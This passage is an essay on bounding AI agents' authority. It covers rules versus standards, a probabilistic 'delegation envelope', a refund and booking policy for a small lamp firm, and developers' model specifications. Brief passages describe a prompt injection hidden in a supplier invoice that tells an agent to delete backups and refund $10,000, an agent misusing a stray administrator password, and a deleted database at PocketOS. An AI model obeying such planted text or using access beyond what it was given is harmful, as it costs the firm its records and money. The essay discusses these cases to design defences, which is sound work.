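Kaplow also separates choosing between a rule and a standard from deciding how detailed a law should be, since a rule can have 20 conditions and a standard can be a single word. A principal whose spending cap works badly can therefore often write a more detailed rule, such as "hold any contract that costs more than $500 over its full term", instead of switching to a standard.

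### The delegation envelope

Many limits need a mixture of facts that software can look up and questions that someone has to judge. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose a way to combine them. Their delegation envelope is the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. An action belongs in it if it meets four conditions:

- Semantic: the action is what the principal actually asked for.
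- Evidentiary: the agent is relying on information that is current and that it is allowed to use.
- Procedural: the agent is using a permitted method, including any required checks.
- Institutional: the agent has the authority to take the action, and any necessary approval.

In the paper's main example, someone tells a company's agent, "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting." The agent must know the new meeting time or ask for it. It must check the current travel policy before it searches, and use flight data less than 15 minutes old. It may act alone only if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the new fare costs at most $200 more. If it finds a cheaper flight by relying on an old travel policy, it has failed, even if the flight would suit the traveller.

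Software can check the fare difference exactly. It can only estimate whether the agent has understood which trip the user means. Armesto and Kolb therefore let the agent take an action, a, only if

P(a meets all four conditions) ≥ α(R),

where R is the severity of the action and the threshold α never falls as R rises. They don't say how to set α, but it follows from the rule that an agent should ask whenever the expected loss from a mistake exceeds the cost of asking. If a mistake would cost L, and asking someone who would catch it costs k, the threshold is 1 − k/L. With k at $5, this gives:

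| Action | Loss if it is wrong | Required probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pay to hold a fare | $50 | 90% |
| Buy a ticket with a $100 cancellation fee | $100 | 95% |
| Buy a nonrefundable ticket | $500 | 99% |

Suppose the agent is 98% sure that it has the right trip, 99% sure of its information, 99.5% sure of its method and 97% sure of its authority. If these are independent, the probability that all four conditions hold is

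0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.97 ≈ 0.936.

The agent may hold the fare but has to ask before buying either ticket. Although each probability is above 95%, the combined probability isn't. If the doubts are related, the combined probability could be anywhere from 93.5% to 97%. Anywhere in that range, the agent could hold the fare and would have to ask before buying the nonrefundable ticket, but whether it could buy the ticket with the cancellation fee without asking would depend on how the doubts were related.

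For an action that could cost $1 million, the required probability is 99.9995%. Showing that an agent is that reliable would take about 600,000 independent decisions without a failure. In effect, the formula therefore requires the agent always to ask before taking the worst actions.

The envelope also depends on the agent's probabilities being accurate, and models tend to be overconfident. An agent that claims to be 99% sure but is right only 90% of the time would buy the nonrefundable ticket, accepting an expected loss of $50 to avoid a $5 question. It is safer for software to verify as many of the conditions as it can. Armesto and Kolb also suggest testing whether the envelope changes when someone rewords a request without changing its meaning. If the agent may buy a ticket when the user writes "rebook" but not when the user writes "change my flight", its limits aren't reliable.

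The envelope also needs conditions on sequences of actions, because checking each action separately can't enforce every rule. For example, a company might let an employee draft and approve payments, but not do both for the same payment.

Armesto and Kolb present all this as a research agenda and haven't tested it. They also point out that a fully authorised action can still be harmful, because the policy that authorises it may be bad.

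### A policy for a small firm

Suppose a five-person firm sells lamps online and uses an agent to answer customers, pay refunds, order supplies, book travel and tidy files. The owner has capped each transaction at $500. In one week, the agent proposes five actions. The table shows how each fares under the cap, and then under the criteria of risk class, reversibility and third-party exposure.

| Action | $500 cap | Worst plausible outcome | Can the firm undo it? | Who else could it hurt? |
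|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $300 to a customer | Allows it | The firm loses $300 | Only if the customer pays it back | Nobody |
| Delete the only backup | Allows it | The firm loses its records | No | Customers waiting for orders |
| Give a customer's address to someone who asks by email | Allows it | A stranger harms the customer | No | The customer |
| Sign a one-year contract at $50 a month | Allows it | The firm wastes $600 | Not until the year ends | Nobody |
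| Book $5,000 of hotel rooms with free cancellation | Stops it | The firm pays $5,000 because nobody cancels in time | Yes, until the deadline | The hotel, slightly |

The cap gives a sensible result only for the refund. Deleting the backup and sharing the address cost nothing, so the cap allows both. It allows the contract because the first payment is only $50. It blocks only the booking, which the firm could cancel for free.

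The three criteria give better answers. The agent can make the booking, provided someone remembers the deadline. The owner should decide on the contract, the backup should stay, and only the customer can agree to share the address. The refund shows why the criteria have to be applied together. Read literally, "ask before doing anything irreversible" would require the agent to ask about every refund, even though the firm can easily absorb a $300 loss.

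Used alone, though, the criteria leave the firm exposed to fraud. If 40 people tell the agent the same convincing lie about a broken lamp, each $300 refund may look harmless, but the total is $12,000. A weekly limit on total refunds would prevent this even if the agent accepted every claim.

The owner could combine the two kinds of limit in a policy like this:

1. Refunds: The agent may refund up to $300 per order and $1,500 a week, and only to the card that paid for the order. The owner decides on anything larger.
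2. Purchases: The software adds up every payment that a purchase commits the firm to. It holds the purchase for the owner if the total is more than $500, unless rule 3 covers it.
3. Bookings: The agent may hold up to $6,000 of bookings at a time if the firm can cancel them free of charge for at least another week. The software cancels each one two days before the deadline unless the owner confirms it.
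4. Files: Anything the agent deletes goes to a bin for 30 days. The agent's login can't empty the bin or touch the backups.
5. Customer details: The software gives the delivery company the address for each paid order. It holds any other message that contains a customer's address until that customer agrees.
6. Everything else: The agent asks the owner before doing anything that could cause serious harm the firm couldn't undo, or that could hurt someone who hasn't agreed to the risk.

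Under this policy, the refund and the booking go ahead, the contract goes to the owner, the backup stays, and the address waits for the customer's consent.

Rules 1 to 5 replace the criteria with facts that software can look up, such as the number of days until a cancellation deadline. These facts don't always match the reason behind the rule. For example, a filter that searches for street addresses wouldn't stop the message "she lives in the blue house opposite the station". The booking rule depends on the cancellation working, so the software should alert the owner if the hotel doesn't confirm it.

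Rule 6 is a standard, and it covers situations the owner didn't think of. Suppose a supplier offers the firm 10% off if it promises to buy from nobody else for two years. The firm would spend less than usual, so none of the other rules would stop the agent from accepting, but the promise would be hard to get out of. A capable model has a good chance of recognising that problem. If such offers became common, the owner could write a rule for them.

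Rule 6 lets the agent use its judgement only to request approval in more cases than the other rules require. Even if a customer convinces it that a $900 refund is fair, it still has to ask for approval.

The owner can use two of Armesto and Kolb's measures to see whether the policy is working. Escalation precision is the share of the agent's requests for approval that were necessary. A request counts as necessary if the human changed the outcome or the policy required a human's consent. Escalation recall is the share of cases requiring approval in which the agent asked before acting. Suppose the agent asks 40 times in a month, 10 of the requests are necessary, and an audit finds two more actions it should have asked about. Precision is 10/40, or 25%, and recall is 10/12, or 83%. The owner needs both figures, because an agent that asks about everything has perfect recall but saves her no time.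 She could use the 30 unnecessary requests to decide which limits to loosen, and the two missed cases to decide what new rule to write.

### What developers train into the model

Rule 6 depends on the model's judgement, and the lamp firm didn't train the model. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document that describes how they want their models to behave.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company wants models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes an order of authority for instructions, in which OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within those, and users direct the model's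 work within the limits set by both.

Several changes to OpenAI's Model Spec affect what an office agent might do, including one to the principle that a model should control its side effects. The previous version (OpenAI, 2025) gave the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". The principle used to be at the root level, which no user or developer can override. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has moved it to the user level, so a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference, because users could already authorise many side effects.

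Other additions are stricter. Under the new Spec, models should not get around a restriction by delegating the task or acting indirectly, so a model blocked from making a payment would not be allowed to email an employee to make it instead. Models should also assume their actions have real side effects, even if the task looks like a simulation, unless explicitly told otherwise. If a model thinks a user might regret a request, such as one to send an angry email, it should say so but let the user decide.

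Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules. They think clear rules make the most sense when mistakes would do serious harm, when a model's judgement may not be robust enough, or when people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. The lamp firm's rules fit these conditions fairly well. Losing the backups would seriously harm the firm, and dishonest customers have an obvious reason to argue with an agent that can be talked into larger refunds.

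The constitution also gives a reason to be careful about training rules into a model. If Anthropic trained Claude to follow the rule "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics", even when this didn't help the person, Claude might learn that protecting itself matters more than meeting people's needs. That attitude could affect its behaviour elsewhere. But payment software doesn't learn from enforcing a refund limit, so this objection doesn't apply to rules outside the model. The firm can set strict limits in its software and still use a model that Anthropic trained mainly to exercise judgement.

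Both companies' documents tell models not to undermine people's ability to correct them or shut them down. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to accept this even when it is confident it is right, because training is imperfect and a model could have harmful values or mistaken beliefs without knowing it.

Both documents describe what the companies want, which may differ from what their models do. OpenAI says its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out. Anthropic similarly says that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany objects that the constitution gives little information about how Anthropic uses it in training. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec for having answers too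 obvious to show a model what to do in difficult cases.

The firm's owner therefore can't learn from either document how often her agent would ask before accepting the supplier's two-year deal. She could estimate this by giving it 20 similar invented offers and counting how often it asks.

### Permissions, judgement and people

The firm's policy places limits in permissions outside the model, in the model's judgement, and with the owner. The permissions can be written as code, which engineers call policy-as-code. The owner, or someone she hires, sets out what the agent may do in a language such as Amazon's Cedar. The agent can request anything, but a separate program checks each request against these rules and carries out only what they allow.

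Limits enforced by software protect the firm even if someone fools the agent. Suppose a supplier's invoice contains hidden text that tells the agent to delete the backups and refund $10,000 to a new card. If the agent is fooled, its judgement won't prevent the harm, and it won't check with the owner. But its login has no access to the backups, and the software blocks refunds to any card that wasn't used to pay for an order.

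The model's judgement can help when the permissions are wrong. Suppose the owner saves an administrator's password in a folder the agent can read, so the agent could delete the backups after all. A well-trained model might recognise that nobody gave it the password for this purpose, and ask before using it. The owner can't count on this, as the deleted database at PocketOS showed.

A person may know something that nobody has entered into the system. Suppose the $5,000 booking is for a trade fair that the owner has decided not to attend this year. The dates and price are correct, so there is no reason for the permissions or the model to block it. The owner notices the mistake when the software asks her to confirm the booking. If she is on holiday and doesn't answer, the software cancels it. That is the right result this year, but it would be a nuisance in a year when she wanted to go.

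The owner can also fail, for example by approving every request at the end of a long day. The permissions protect the firm from this only if a quick approval can't override them. Deleting a backup should therefore require her to sign in with a separate account, not just tap "approve" on her phone.

These protections are much weaker if they depend on each other. Suppose the agent proposes 100 harmful actions that the permissions would allow. If the agent recognises 80 of them as harmful and asks the owner about those, she can stop at most 80, because she never sees the other 20. The software could show her a random tenth of the actions the agent takes alone, but on average this would reveal only two of the 20, after the agent had acted.

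It is better for the software to determine when to ask for approval, wherever it can detect the type of action. It can detect a new contract, a booking or a message containing a customer's address, whether or not the agent considers the action harmful. The agent's judgement then matters most for actions the software can't classify, such as the promise to the supplier.
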